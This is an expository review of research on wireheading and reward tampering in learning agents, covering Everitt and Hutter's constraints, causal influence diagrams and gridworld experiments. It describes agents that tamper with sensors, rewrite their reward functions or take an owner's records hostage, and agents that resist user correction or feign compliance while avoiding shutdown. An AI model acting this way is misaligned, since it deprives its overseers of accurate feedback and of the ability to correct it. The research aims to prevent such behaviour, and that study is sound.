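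This is a fair reply to anyone who expects a planner to work without an accurate model. But an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer will make false predictions, and it can learn from them if it survives. A mistake about what the utility function refers to can occur without any false predictions. Suppose the robot's model has one variable for whether the floor is clean and another for whether the camera shows a clean floor. If nothing has ever blocked the camera, the two variables have always agreed, and an algorithm that learns from examples may match "clean floor" to the wrong one. The robot will then hang up its photograph, even though its model is accurate and all its predictions are correct.

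Two models may also fit the history equally well but locate the floor differently. Hibbard's agent chooses λ(h) only by its length and predictions, not by how well it represents the floor. Suppose one model is 100 bits long and the other 101. The first is only twice as probable, but the agent relies on it completely. If the next observation is four times as probable under the second model, the agent switches models, and its goal may change too. An agent that averaged over both models, as AIXI does, would start with weights of 2/3 and 1/3 and could look for actions that are good under both.

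*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) studies what an agent should do when it replaces the model in which its goal was defined. Suppose a designer defines a temperature goal in terms of the movement of atoms, and the agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects and may not appear at all. The old utility function cannot be applied to the new model until someone translates it.

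De Blanc's method matches each state of the new model with a probability distribution over states of the old one. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states under that distribution. To find the best match, a program searches for translations between the models in both directions. It translates a state into the other model, predicts the result of an action there, translates the result back, and compares it with the original model's own prediction. It makes a similar comparison for observations and tries to minimize the total mismatch.

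He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the new second cell with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It divided the new middle cell almost equally between the old second and third. The translated goal is to stand at the right end, as most people would expect.

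De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large models. The corridor is also an easy case, because the agent can recognise the right end by sight. If its goal had been to stand in the second cell from the left, the same translation would give the five cells utilities of 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0. The agent would treat the middle cell as about half as good as the second, and no further observation of the corridor could show whether the designer would agree.

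## Reward as evidence about a principal's utility function

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposes an agent that learns its utility function from experience, whereas somebody would otherwise have to specify what a model-based agent should value before it starts. He begins by criticising reward maximisers such as AIXI, for which a task like winning at chess is only a means to reward.

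Dewey's agent considers many possible utility functions. It gives each one a probability that depends on the history, and scores a possible future history h by averaging over them:

score(h) = Σ_u P(u | h) · u(h)

If a history leaves the agent 90 per cent sure of a utility function that assigns the history 10, and 10 per cent sure of one that assigns it 0, the history's score is 9. The agent may observe rewards, but they matter only as evidence of which utility function is right. A LessWrong post, *value learners and wireheading*, describes the design as an agent with a mutable value system.

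The designer has to give the agent two sets of probabilities, one for what will happen and one for which utility function is right given what has happened. If the two sets are inconsistent, the agent can gain by steering what it learns.

### Cake or Death

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, illustrates this with a toy problem. An agent is unsure whether cakes or deaths are good and considers both equally likely. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmer which is good before choosing.

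Suppose the agent judges its future actions by its present, evenly split values. One cake is then worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5. If it asks, it will do one or the other with equal probability, for an average value of 1. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, for a value of 1.5, so it chooses not to ask.

The agent should instead judge each future by the values it will hold in that future. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it asks.

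A subtler problem remains when the agent has worked out that the programmer will answer "cake". It will bake one cake and score 1 if it asks, but if it doesn't, its values stay evenly split and it scores 1.5 by causing three deaths, so it avoids the question. If cakes were the easier option, it would want to ask, and would even give up some utility to get the answer.

The agent knows what its values will be but doesn't hold them yet. With facts, a Bayesian who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince them of something should already believe it. Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics applies the same rule to values. Whatever the agent does, the expected future probability that a utility function is right must equal its present probability. The agent may still ask a question that will move that probability from 0.5 to 0 or 1, provided that it considers both answers equally likely.

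This requirement is still not enough. Suppose the agent can make either cake or death, three of one or one of the other, and will learn which is easier before it acts. If its values stay evenly split, it expects a utility of 1.5. If a reliable source is going to tell it that the harder option is the right one, it expects only 1, so it avoids the source. If the source is going to say that the easier option is right, it expects 3, so it wants to hear the message. Because cake and death are equally likely to be the easier option, the expected probability of each being right stays at 0.5 and the requirement holds. Armstrong therefore strengthens the requirement so that it must also hold given any fact, such as the fact that cakes are easier to make.

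### The principal and the two rewards

Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter apply this idea to rewards in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent takes a single action a, which leads to a state s of the world. A principal with a utility function u∗, which the agent doesn't know, looks at the state and emits an inner reward:

ř = u∗(s)

As in the state-based version of the delusion box described earlier, the agent sees only the observed reward, which has passed through the state's delusion function d_s:

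r = d_s(ř)

In the chess example, the principal is a judge who gives 1 when the agent wins, −1 when it loses and 0 otherwise. In an honest state, d_s returns its input unchanged.

The agent has two sets of beliefs. One, B, covers states and observed rewards. B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability of observing reward r in state s. Any planner that uses a model of the world to maximise reward needs both probabilities.

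C covers utility functions. It starts from a prior C(u), and C(r | s) is the combined weight of all functions for which u(s) = r. After observing r in state s, the agent discards every function that gives s a different value and rescales the rest:

C(u | s, r) = C(u) / C(r | s) if u(s) = r, and 0 otherwise

B and C both give probabilities for rewards, but B predicts the number the agent will receive and C predicts the number the principal would give. Everitt and Hutter assume that B and C agree in honest states, but the two can differ widely in other states. If a chess agent that doesn't know which positions are wins has reprogrammed its sensor to report a win, C might give each of the three rewards a probability of 1/3, while B gives a reward of 1 a probability of 1.

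### Why learning from rewards is not enough

The value of an action is the utility the agent expects, judged by what it will believe after seeing the reward:

V(a) = Σ_{s,r,u} B(s | a) · B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) · u(s)

Every function that survives an observation of r in state s gives s the value r, so their average is also r. The sum over u therefore collapses:

V(a) = Σ_{s,r} B(s | a) · B(r | s) · r

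This is the expected observed reward, so without a further constraint the agent behaves exactly like a reward maximiser. If the agent can make its sensor report 1, it will conclude that the principal likes whatever state the agent is in.

The agent makes this mistake because it updates on the observed reward as if it were the inner one. It would do better with a belief about how each state distorts the reward. Everitt and Hutter think maximising the expected inner reward under such a belief would probably solve the problem directly. But they fear nobody could specify that belief for an agent whose internal description of the world is opaque, as in a neural network.

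### The constraint and the theorem

Everitt and Hutter instead restrict which actions the agent may take. An action preserves consistency if, in every state s that it might lead to, the two beliefs agree about every reward:

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

The agent may choose only among such actions. A designer can apply this rule by querying the agent's beliefs, without a list of the ways to tamper with a sensor.

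Under a permitted action, the agent can't expect to shift its beliefs about utility in any particular direction. The average of C(u | s, r) over the rewards it might see is

Σ_r B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) = Σ_{r : u(s) = r} C(r | s) · C(u) / C(r | s) = C(u)

The constraint allows B(r | s) to be replaced with C(r | s), which then cancels. Only one term remains in the sum, because u gives s exactly one value. The expected posterior is therefore the prior, and the value of a permitted action reduces to

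V(a) = Σ_{s,u} B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s)

Under Everitt and Hutter's no-wireheading theorem, the value of a permitted action does not depend on the observed reward. The agent compares these actions only by the utility of the states they lead to, averaged over the possible utility functions and weighted by their current probabilities.

The agent can still learn from the reward it sees. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change your opinion about whether there is any milk, but seeing some should. Wireheading corresponds to holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes as you open the door.

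An agent could maximise the reduced formula directly, without a constraint. If C stayed fixed, this agent would never learn. If the agent used an updated C at each step, its goal would change each time, and it would have a reason to prevent the next update, like the agent that won't ask about cake.

### An example with two utility functions

Suppose two utility functions, u_A and u_B, are equally likely, and the agent can choose between an honest state and a deluded one in which the sensor always reports 1.

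| | Honest state | Deluded state |
|---|---|---|
| Utility under u_A | 1 | 0 |
| Utility under u_B | 0 | 1 |
| Probability of observing 1, according to belief B | 0.5 | 1 |
| Probability that the principal would emit 1, according to belief C | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected observed reward | 0.5 | 1 |
| Does the constraint permit it? | Yes | No |

A reward maximiser picks the deluded state. An unconstrained value learner does too, because a reward of 1 in that state rules out u_A and leaves u_B, under which the state is worth 1. Under the prior, each state is worth 0.5. The extra 0.5 comes entirely from the agent's plan to convince itself of u_B.

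In the deluded state, the agent is certain to observe a reward of 1, but C gives that reward a probability of only 0.5. The constraint therefore rules out that state, and the agent chooses the honest one.

The constraint can make the agent give up expected utility. If u_B had a probability of 0.8, the deluded state would be worth 0.8 under the prior and the honest state 0.2, but the constraint would still exclude the deluded state. The agent would get only 0.2 unless it could reach the same situation with a working sensor.

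### The chess examples and the experiment

Everitt and Hutter calculate a similar case. A chess agent can reach either a neutral position or a lost one, and can set its sensor in any way. Two candidate utility functions both value the neutral position at 0. The correct one has probability 2/3 and values the lost position at −1, while the other has probability 1/3 and values it at 1.

The unconstrained agent loses on purpose and fixes its sensor at 1. The reward of 1 rules out the correct utility function, so the agent values this plan at 1 and an honest neutral position at 0. The constrained agent values an honest loss at 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so it prefers the neutral position.

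The paper wrongly lists a sensor stuck at 0 and a sensor that swaps 1 and −1 as actions the constraint permits in either position. Both are harmless in the neutral position, where the reward is 0 anyway. But the constraint, as the paper defines it, excludes both in the lost position. There, C gives a reward of 0 no probability, and a swapped sensor would report 1 with probability 2/3, while C gives that reward a probability of 1/3. The conclusion still holds, because the agent has no reason to lose honestly either.

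A small simulation used 20 states, each combining one of five inner situations with one of four sensors. One sensor was accurate, one reversed the sign of the reward, one was stuck at −3 and one was stuck at 3. Rewards were whole numbers from −3 to 3. There were ten possible utility functions, built from straight lines and sine waves, and simpler ones had more prior weight. The agent could move to any state.

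The reward maximiser always picked a state with the sensor stuck at 3. The constrained agent worked out C from B in two states known to be honest, then chose among permitted actions. Under most parameter settings, the constraint permitted only honest states. The sign-reversing sensor usually failed the test because the prior was not symmetrical.

The simulation confirms that the calculation works when the agent has an accurate model of its own sensors. It doesn't test whether an agent could learn such a model, or what happens over several steps.

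Everitt and Hutter expect the same construction to work for other kinds of feedback. If r stands for an action by the principal rather than a number, the model covers inverse reinforcement learning, including proposals like Sezener's. The same danger applies, because such an agent could alter its view of the principal's behaviour to make a utility function that is easier to satisfy look right.

### Matching the two beliefs

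The theorem doesn't require the true utility function u∗ to be among the candidates. If u∗ is missing, the agent still has no incentive to tamper with its sensor, but it can't learn what the principal wants.

The theorem requires B and C to agree in honest states. Everitt and Hutter suggest deriving C from B using a few states the designer knows to be honest. In the example with u_A and u_B, one honest state is enough. Only u_A gives that state a 1, so u_A's prior weight must equal B's probability of observing a 1 there, which is 0.5. When several functions give a state the same value, the designer needs more honest states and must solve a system of linear equations. With ten functions and seven rewards, two well-chosen states were enough.

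This works only for a finite list of candidate utility functions. For a universal agent, one would want a prior over all computable utility functions that agrees with a prior over all computable environments. Everitt and Hutter leave open whether two such priors would be close enough.

The constraint could also require only an approximate match. If utilities and rewards can only be 0 or 1, and the constraint let the two probabilities of a 1 differ by up to 0.05, tampering could raise an action's value by at most 0.05. With more possible rewards, the errors for each reward can add up.

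Another problem is that a broad class of candidates includes utility functions that assign value to the observed reward itself. No reward can refute such a function, because every sensor reading is consistent with it. Everitt and Hutter suggest that its prior weight may be too small to matter. They also sketch a class of functions that sum the values of many small patches of the agent's description of the world. If the sensor takes up only a few patches, tampering with it changes the total very little.

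### Having something permitted to do

Everitt and Hutter assume that at least one action preserves consistency. This assumption is easy to satisfy in a toy model, but the constraint applies to every state that an action might lead to, however unlikely. An action with a one-in-a-billion chance of leaving the sensor stuck at 1 normally violates it. If a robot's sensor might break no matter what the robot does, the robot could have no permitted actions.

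They ask whether it would be enough for the beliefs to agree on average over the states an action might lead to. Armstrong's case about easy and hard options suggests this would be dangerous. Suppose a coin toss decides whether cakes or deaths are easy, and the agent can rig its feedback so that it always endorses the easy option. The agent then gets each answer half the time, as C predicts, so the rigged feedback meets the requirement to agree on average.

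The agent would score this plan at 3, because it would always make three of whatever it had come to value. But the easy option is right only half the time, so the plan is actually worth 1.5. Honest feedback is worth 2, because the right option is equally likely to yield three or one. A state-by-state constraint detects the rigging because, once the coin has landed, the answer is certain under B but not under C.

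### Delusion by accident

To justify learning from the observed reward, Everitt and Hutter assume that the sensor reports the inner reward accurately unless the agent deliberately tampers with it. The constraint removes the motive to tamper, so the observed reward should still equal the inner reward. This argument doesn't cover accidents, tampering by other people, or a principal whose judgement the agent has corrupted. The inner reward equals u∗(s) by definition, so the model can represent a judge who awards a 1 under threat only as a fault in d_s.

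*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) drops this assumption and lets the agent act for many steps. Each state has a true reward and an observed reward, which may differ for any reason. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum observed reward.

If rewards can be corrupted in any way, no agent can do well in every possible world. For each world, there is another in which the true rewards are reversed, so that 0.9 becomes 0.1, but a different corruption produces the same observed rewards. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so behavior that earns high true reward in one will do badly in the other. Everitt and colleagues measure performance by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knows which world it is in. They prove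 that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

The problem is much easier if at most a few states are corrupt, the agent can move about freely, and many states have high true rewards. Even then, an agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence of true rewards can do almost as badly as possible. If 100 states might be corrupt, its worst-case regret approaches 0.99 per step, out of a maximum reward of 1.

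To see why, suppose the agent has visited every state and settled on a favourite state. The class may contain another world with the same observed rewards, in which the favourite has the lowest true reward and some other state has a true reward of 1. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it stays with its favourite in both. This is a worst-case result. An agent with a good prior might rightly consider the second world very unlikely, but more experience would never correct a bad prior.

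The remedy is feedback about states other than the one the agent is in, which Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback. It might come from stories, a supervisor's actions, or a careful human evaluation of another situation. A robot that has left the shower can then learn the true reward for standing in it. If at most two states corrupt the feedback, and the agent can learn about the shower from five states, a majority of the reports must be right. Under such conditions the agent can learn the true rewards, and its average regret goes to zero.

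This requires the errors to depend on which state the agent is in when it receives the feedback. A supervisor with a mistaken opinion of showers will give the same wrong report from all five states, so the majority will be wrong.

### More than one step

*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) extends the constraint to agents that keep acting and learning. The agent plans using a reward predictor, a component that learns from human feedback what to reward. The agent may follow a policy only if it expects that, on average, the predictor's future belief in each possible reward function will equal the predictor's present belief.

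They prove that this removes any direct incentive to corrupt the feedback. The agent is indifferent between two permitted policies that produce the same actions and observations and differ only in the feedback they generate. Everitt and Hutter call a similar comparison somewhat contrived, because a policy that leaves the feedback intact will usually give the agent better information and so lead it to act differently.

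The test also gives the wrong result when the agent knows more than the predictor. Suppose the agent is sure that the householder wants clean floors, while the predictor gives this a probability of 0.5. The agent expects honest feedback to raise the predictor's probability to 1, so every policy that lets the feedback through fails the test. A policy that blocks the feedback would leave the probability at 0.5 and pass.

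Everitt and Hutter warn that in some cases no policy might pass. They suggest comparing the expected future belief with the one expected under some default policy. If the default is to let the householder speak, a policy that allows honest feedback passes, and one that cuts the householder off fails.

Another option is to give the agent and the predictor the same beliefs. A consistent Bayesian always expects its future belief to equal its present one, so every policy satisfies the constraint, making it unnecessary. But exact Bayesian reasoning is often computationally intractable, and engineers find it convenient to build systems from separate parts. An agent that shares the predictor's beliefs may also still prefer corrupt states, because it can't tell from a plain reward signal whether a state is good or merely produces high observed rewards.

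*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) distinguishes two properties of a learning process. A process is unriggable, roughly, if the agent's actions can't change the expected result of its learning. It is uninfluenceable if the result depends only on facts that the agent's actions can't change. With a riggable process, the agent may accept a guaranteed loss under every possible reward function to push its learning in a convenient direction. An unriggable process prevents this, but the agent may still manipulate it, for instance by inverting what it learns.

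The 2016 constraint permits some sensor tampering that misleads the agent. In the example with u_A and u_B, suppose the agent can also reach a state with the same inner situation as the honest state, but with a sensor that swaps 0 and 1. It would then observe a 1 with probability 0.5, exactly as C predicts, so the constraint permits the swap. If u_A is true, the agent observes a 0 and becomes certain of u_B. If it had a second step, it would expect a utility of 1 from acting on u_B but get 0.

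The agent has no motive either to swap the sensor or to avoid swapping it. Everitt and Hutter expected their agent to prefer unaltered sensors, because altering a signal can never make it more informative. That argument works against a sensor stuck at 0, which destroys information. It doesn't work against a swapped sensor, because the signal still carries all the information and the agent misreads it.

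An uninfluenceable process would prevent this, but the designer would have to settle much more in advance. According to *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, if the agent is to learn by asking a parent, someone has to define "asking" and "parent".

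## Reward tampering in causal diagrams

A reward usually passes through several parts before it reaches an agent. For example, a camera films a room, a program turns the picture into a number, and a person sometimes corrects the program. A delusion function combines everything that can go wrong on the way. In 2018, Everitt and Hutter instead drew each part as a node in a graph, with arrows from causes to effects, and examined every node that the agent's actions might affect.

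The causal diagrams show three arrangements. In the first, a designer writes a reward function in advance. In the second, a person hands out the rewards. In the third, a reward predictor learns the reward function from a person's feedback while the agent is running. In all three, the designers intend the agent to earn reward by changing the state of the world, but its actions may also affect the other nodes in the diagram. An AI that runs a city according to residents' feedback on a website might submit feedback of its own. A household robot that can't break into its encrypted reward channel might take its owner's vinyl records hostage and break one whenever it receives less than the maximum reward.

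As with the delusion box, an agent that maximises received reward has no reason to prefer getting it in the intended way. Everitt and Hutter add that writing a penalty for tampering into the reward function doesn't help if the agent can replace the function, because the new one may not contain the penalty.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) focuses on two problems. The agent may change the reward function, or it may change the information that the function receives. The paper, first released in 2019, supersedes the 2018 report and describes designs that remove the incentive for each kind of tampering.

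### A path test for incentives

The paper uses causal influence diagrams, which have nodes for the agent's decisions, for its utility and for other facts about the world. The arrows never form a loop. An arrow into a decision means that the agent knows the earlier node when it decides. Any other arrow means that one node may affect another. Here is a small example:

```
A₁ ────→ S₂ ────→ R₂
 │                ↑
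 └─────→ Θ₂ ──────┘
         ↑
         Θ*
```

A₁ is the agent's first action, S₂ is the state that follows, and Θ₂ is the reward function in force at that point. S₂ and Θ₂ together determine the reward R₂, which is the agent's utility. Θ* is the reward function the user intends, and it affects Θ₂ through the user's corrections.

An agent can have an incentive to control a node only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that node, to its utility. The designer wants the agent to use the path A₁ → S₂ → R₂, but the agent may also gain by changing the reward function, through the path A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂. No path leads from A₁ to Θ*, so the agent can't have an incentive to change what the user intends.

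*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) proves this test for diagrams with a single decision. Some choice of probabilities and utilities produces the incentive if and only if there is a path. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive but can't establish that it exists. Models of tampering involve many decisions, but one can treat the choice of a whole policy as a single decision, or fix the agent's later policies in advance.

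The definition of the incentive compares imagined cases. Suppose a program chooses posts for a user, and its utility is the number of clicks. The comparison keeps the post the same but gives the user the opinions that a different post would have produced. If this changes the expected number of clicks, the program can influence its utility through the user's opinions.

If every path from a node to the utility passes through one of the agent's own later decisions, the agent can gain from influencing the node only by making it more informative, for instance by cleaning a dirty lens. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) calls this an incentive for information, as opposed to direct control.

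*MONA* (2025) applies the path test to a training method that optimises each action only for its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. An ordinary agent's action has paths to all later states and rewards. Under this method, the paths end within the same step, so the agent has no incentive to prepare tampering that would raise later rewards. It may still have an incentive to tamper within one step.

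### Rocks, diamonds and the two kinds of tampering

In the running example of the tampering paper, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The user wants diamonds, and no rocks, in a goal area. The reward at each step is

R = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

The parameters should be 1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but they start reversed. If the agent walks over the user's tile, the user corrects them. Each parameter also has its own tile, which switches the parameter between −1 and 1 when the agent steps on it.

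The grid contains one diamond and two rocks. If all three fit in the goal area, the agent can earn at most 1 per step under the intended reward function and 2 under the initial one. Setting both parameters to 1 raises the maximum to 3, so a reward maximiser with enough time does this and collects all three objects.

The user expects the reward function to end up as intended, provided that the agent neither walks around the user nor steps on the parameter tiles. The agent commits reward function tampering if it influences the function by breaking such conditions. The definition therefore depends on the designer's assumptions, without which nothing distinguishes tampering from other ways of getting reward.

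In another version of the grid, the reward function is correct, but its only input is the agent's observations, which cover the four tiles to the agent's upper right. The function counts the diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. By visiting a special tile, the agent can stick a picture of a diamond over part of its view, and the picture stays there as the agent moves. The agent gets the most reward by covering all four visible tiles with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area. The function still counts correctly, but its input is false. Everitt and colleagues call this input tampering, and Ring and Orseau's delusion box is an extreme case.

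A path doesn't prove that an incentive exists, so the paper claims only that a reward maximiser *may* have an incentive to tamper. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that it does if a single action can lock all future rewards at a higher level than any honest course of action would earn, much as the delusion box can. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that such an agent would have an incentive to stop people from switching it off or undoing the change. Until it could stop them, it might do its task only to avoid suspicion.

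### Judging plans by the present reward function

Schmidhuber's work on the Gödel machine suggested a remedy for reward function tampering. The agent predicts the states that a plan would lead to and scores them with the reward function it has now. At step k, it chooses the plan with the highest expected value of

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ) instead of Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

where both sums run over all later steps t. Rewriting the function can't directly raise the first sum, because Θₖ is already fixed when the agent acts. This requires a function that the agent can apply to imagined futures. If a person hands out the rewards, the agent would first have to infer that function from signals that it may have corrupted.

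The reward function may still change, and the agent's later decisions will then follow the new one. Everitt and colleagues distinguish agents that take this into account from agents that plan as though their present reward function will always guide them.

Suppose 20 steps remain, and the agent can have both rocks in place after 8 steps if it walks over the user's tile, or after 10 if it walks around. An agent that ignores future changes to its reward function scores the direct route at 12 × 2 = 24 and the detour at 10 × 2 = 20. It takes the direct route, the user corrects its reward function, and the agent then collects the diamond as intended. An agent that considers future changes foresees the correction. If the correction would lead it to have the diamond in place after 8 steps, its current reward function scores the direct route at 12 × −1 = −12. The agent therefore walks around the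 user and keeps collecting rocks.

The better result depends partly on the grid's layout. The user stands directly below the agent's starting point, on the way to the rocks. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent that ignores changes would have no reason to go there and would never learn about diamonds. It also would not avoid a parameter tile that lay on its shortest route.

Both results assume that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. Otherwise an agent might change its function to convince others that it will cooperate. Rewards must also depend only on the state of the world, so that the present function doesn't favour one future function over another. The result for the agent that considers changes also assumes that the function carries no information about how the world works. Without this assumption, the agent might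 alter the function to learn something from the user's reaction.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that considers changes to its reward function may resist correction. They say the better design depends on whether it matters more to protect the function from accidents or to let the user change it. They expect Q-learning to ignore such changes naturally, while some variants of SARSA, an algorithm that learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may consider them.

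Ignoring changes also has drawbacks, which Everitt and Hutter list in the 2018 report. The agent doesn't defend its reward function against hackers. If it builds helpers to pursue its present goal, correcting the agent later doesn't correct them. It may know that people condemn stealing but steal anyway, because its reward predictor hasn't learned this yet. And it doesn't resist being converted into an agent that considers changes, although that agent would resist being converted back.

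*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turns the idea into a practical method. When a reward differs from what the program predicted, the program trains two copies of itself, one with the new experience and one without. It scores both copies by its current estimates of reward and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score.

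In one version of rocks and diamonds, the reward function starts out correct, but a switch raises the observed reward for a rock from −1 to 10. An ordinary learner exploits the switch. Averaged over ten runs, the protected learner performed about as well as a program trained on the true rewards.

The method needs some initial experience without tampering, which here came from a grid without the switch. It also needs accurate estimates. If the estimated performance of each copy is within ε of its true performance, accepting an experience can lower true performance by at most 2ε compared with discarding it. The method also seems likely to inherit the resistance to correction. In the original grid, where the initial function rewards rocks, a correction from the user would make the agent perform worse by its current standards, so the rule should reject it.

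### Learning from feedback without an incentive to steer it

An agent that ignores future corrections can't plan for them. Everitt and colleagues offer two designs for agents that can. Both are based on the uninfluenceable learning described earlier, in which the result of learning depends only on facts the agent can't change.

In direct learning, the agent maximises the intended function Θ* and, like Dewey's agent, treats feedback only as evidence about that function. The agent can gain from the feedback only by making it more informative, by the rule about information. In the gridworld, an agent that knows the user's corrections are trustworthy visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds. This again assumes that feedback doesn't affect the world or the rewards directly and carries information only about Θ*.

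The designer has to specify how probable each piece of feedback is under each possible Θ*. The agent can't learn this from experience, because it never observes Θ* or the intended rewards. Suppose the designer specifies that the user's messages are right 99 per cent of the time and makes no allowance for faults. If a fault produces the message "rocks", an undecided agent becomes 99 per cent sure that the user wants rocks. It can't recognise the fault, even though it had no incentive to cause it.

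The counterfactual design doesn't require the designer to specify these probabilities. The agent optimizes the reward function that it predicts the user would have installed if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. In the gridworld, that policy might be to go to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that the function would then reward diamonds, so it collects diamonds. Stepping on the parameter tiles changes the actual function but not the one the agent optimizes.

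Everitt and colleagues admit that an agent might seek information by unacceptable means, such as forcefully interrogating the user. Both designs may also ignore a genuine correction. A direct learner with a poor model of the user may dismiss it as uninformative, and a counterfactual agent may disregard it because the user would not have made it under the safe policy. In the 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter add that a counterfactual agent can't ask for a particular piece of information and gets it only if the safe policy would have come across it.

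They propose combining the approaches. The agent plans for what it will learn, but ignores possible changes to the learning process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace the process with one that always returns the current reward function, and the agent has no incentive to prevent this.

### Rewarding beliefs instead of observations

An agent that judges plans by its present reward function still gives a high score to a view full of fake diamonds, because that function would count them. Opryshko and colleagues also tested their method on a task in which a bucket makes every tile look like a watered tomato. To score the two copies, they supplied a model of the world without the illusion.

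When the agent and its reward function share a camera, the agent may avoid covering the lens because it needs the images to plan. If they have separate cameras, the agent can falsify the reward function's input without losing its own.

One possible solution is to give the reward function the whole history of actions and observations, so that the reward can depend on what the agent did. In the gridworld, the function could reward the agent only if it takes one step up, moves right and then stops, which delivers the diamond. But a designer who knows the right moves could program them directly.

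Hibbard's idea of computing utility from the agent's model of the world is more practical. The reward function receives the agent's belief state, a summary of the history that the agent uses to predict future observations. In the gridworld, the agent starts with a clear view, and trying to add a fifth fake picture removes the other four. Keeping track of the real diamond, whatever the pictures show, helps the model predict such changes.

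But a new model may represent the same belief differently. Suppose the agent is 90 per cent confident that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One model might record this as (0.9, 0.1) and its successor as (0.1, 0.9). An unchanged reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that takes such changes into account may resist improvements to its model, much as Hibbard's agents might. Everitt and colleagues reply that the agent can plan as though its present model will stay in use, which removes the incentive if the reward function is fixed and the model is private.

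The reward function must also interpret the belief states correctly, or the agent may seek out beliefs that the function misinterprets. Everitt and colleagues consider correct interpretation possible in principle, because an agent that doesn't tamper with its model keeps a stable relation between the world and its beliefs. The observations must also sometimes show whether the task is done. If no observation depended on the real diamond, a model trained to predict observations could predict them just as well without representing it.

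### A taxonomy for partially embedded agents

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, doubt that beliefs are safe from tampering. They start with AIXI and move parts of the agent into the environment, where its actions can change them. This gives six targets:

| Target | How the agent alters it | When the agent may gain |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Overwrites the reward with the maximum | Whenever it can reach the signal |
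| Reward function | Maps every state to the maximum reward | When it can reach the function |
| Observation | Replaces what it perceives | When rewards depend on observations |
| Observation function | Makes every state look rewarding | When rewards depend on observations |
| Belief | Writes the most rewarding belief into memory | When rewards depend on beliefs |
| Belief update rule | Makes all evidence support that belief | When rewards depend on beliefs |

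A cleaning robot that gets more reward for believing that a room is tidy might find the place in its memory that stores this belief and edit it. Majha and colleagues consider it unclear whether an agent that updates its beliefs by exact Bayesian reasoning could do this or would have a reason to.

This is consistent with the result about belief-based rewards, because the two papers describe different agents. The agent that edits its memory maximises the rewards it will receive for its later beliefs. The agent in the tampering paper evaluates the edit with its present model, which predicts that the room will still be untidy afterwards.

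Majha and colleagues tested the first four targets in AIXIjs by adding new versions of the wireheading tile. One makes the reward function return the maximum for every state, and two others make the agent see reward dispensers everywhere. On grids from 7 × 7 to 20 × 20, the agents did not always notice the opportunity, but they wireheaded consistently once they planned far enough ahead. Majha and colleagues did not simulate tampering with beliefs, the most contentious part of their taxonomy.

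They also define vulnerability to wireheading. In an environment q, let Π_D(q) be the policies of a dualistic agent, whose actions directly affect only the state, and let Π_P(q) be the policies of a partially embedded agent. An environment is "non-simple" if neither set contains every possible policy. The partially embedded agent is *wirehead-vulnerable* if the two sets differ in every non-simple environment, and *strongly wirehead-vulnerable* if they have no policy in common in any non-simple environment.

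The sets should contain the policies that each agent would choose, since an embedded agent obviously has more options. The word "every" still makes the definitions too demanding. If both agents choose the same policies in just one non-simple environment, because it has nothing to tamper with, the embedded agent doesn't count as vulnerable, however readily it wireheads elsewhere. Majha and colleagues acknowledge a different problem, that their definition may also cover welcome changes, such as an agent improving how it collects data. They add that it is unclear how to tell vulnerable agents from strongly vulnerable ones.

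"Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents" conjectures that every misalignment between agent and designer is either wireheading or specification gaming, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the reward function without altering anything. Everitt and colleagues mention a third possible type but leave it aside. In this type, a trained model pursues a goal that differs from the one its designers used in training.

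### Missing arrows and imperfect learners

All of these designs rely on the diagram being correct. Suppose a company publishes its robots' reward functions and customers use them to choose which robots to buy. The reward function then affects the world directly, and a diagram that treats the function as private lacks the arrow for this effect. A robot might then have a reason to change its reward function even if it judges every plan by its current one.

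The diagrams also assume fixed channels for actions and observations. A very capable agent might build new channels and use them to manipulate what its original sensors detect. Everitt and Hutter note that their idealised agents plan only in terms of their original actions and observations, but they leave open how to guarantee this in a practical program.

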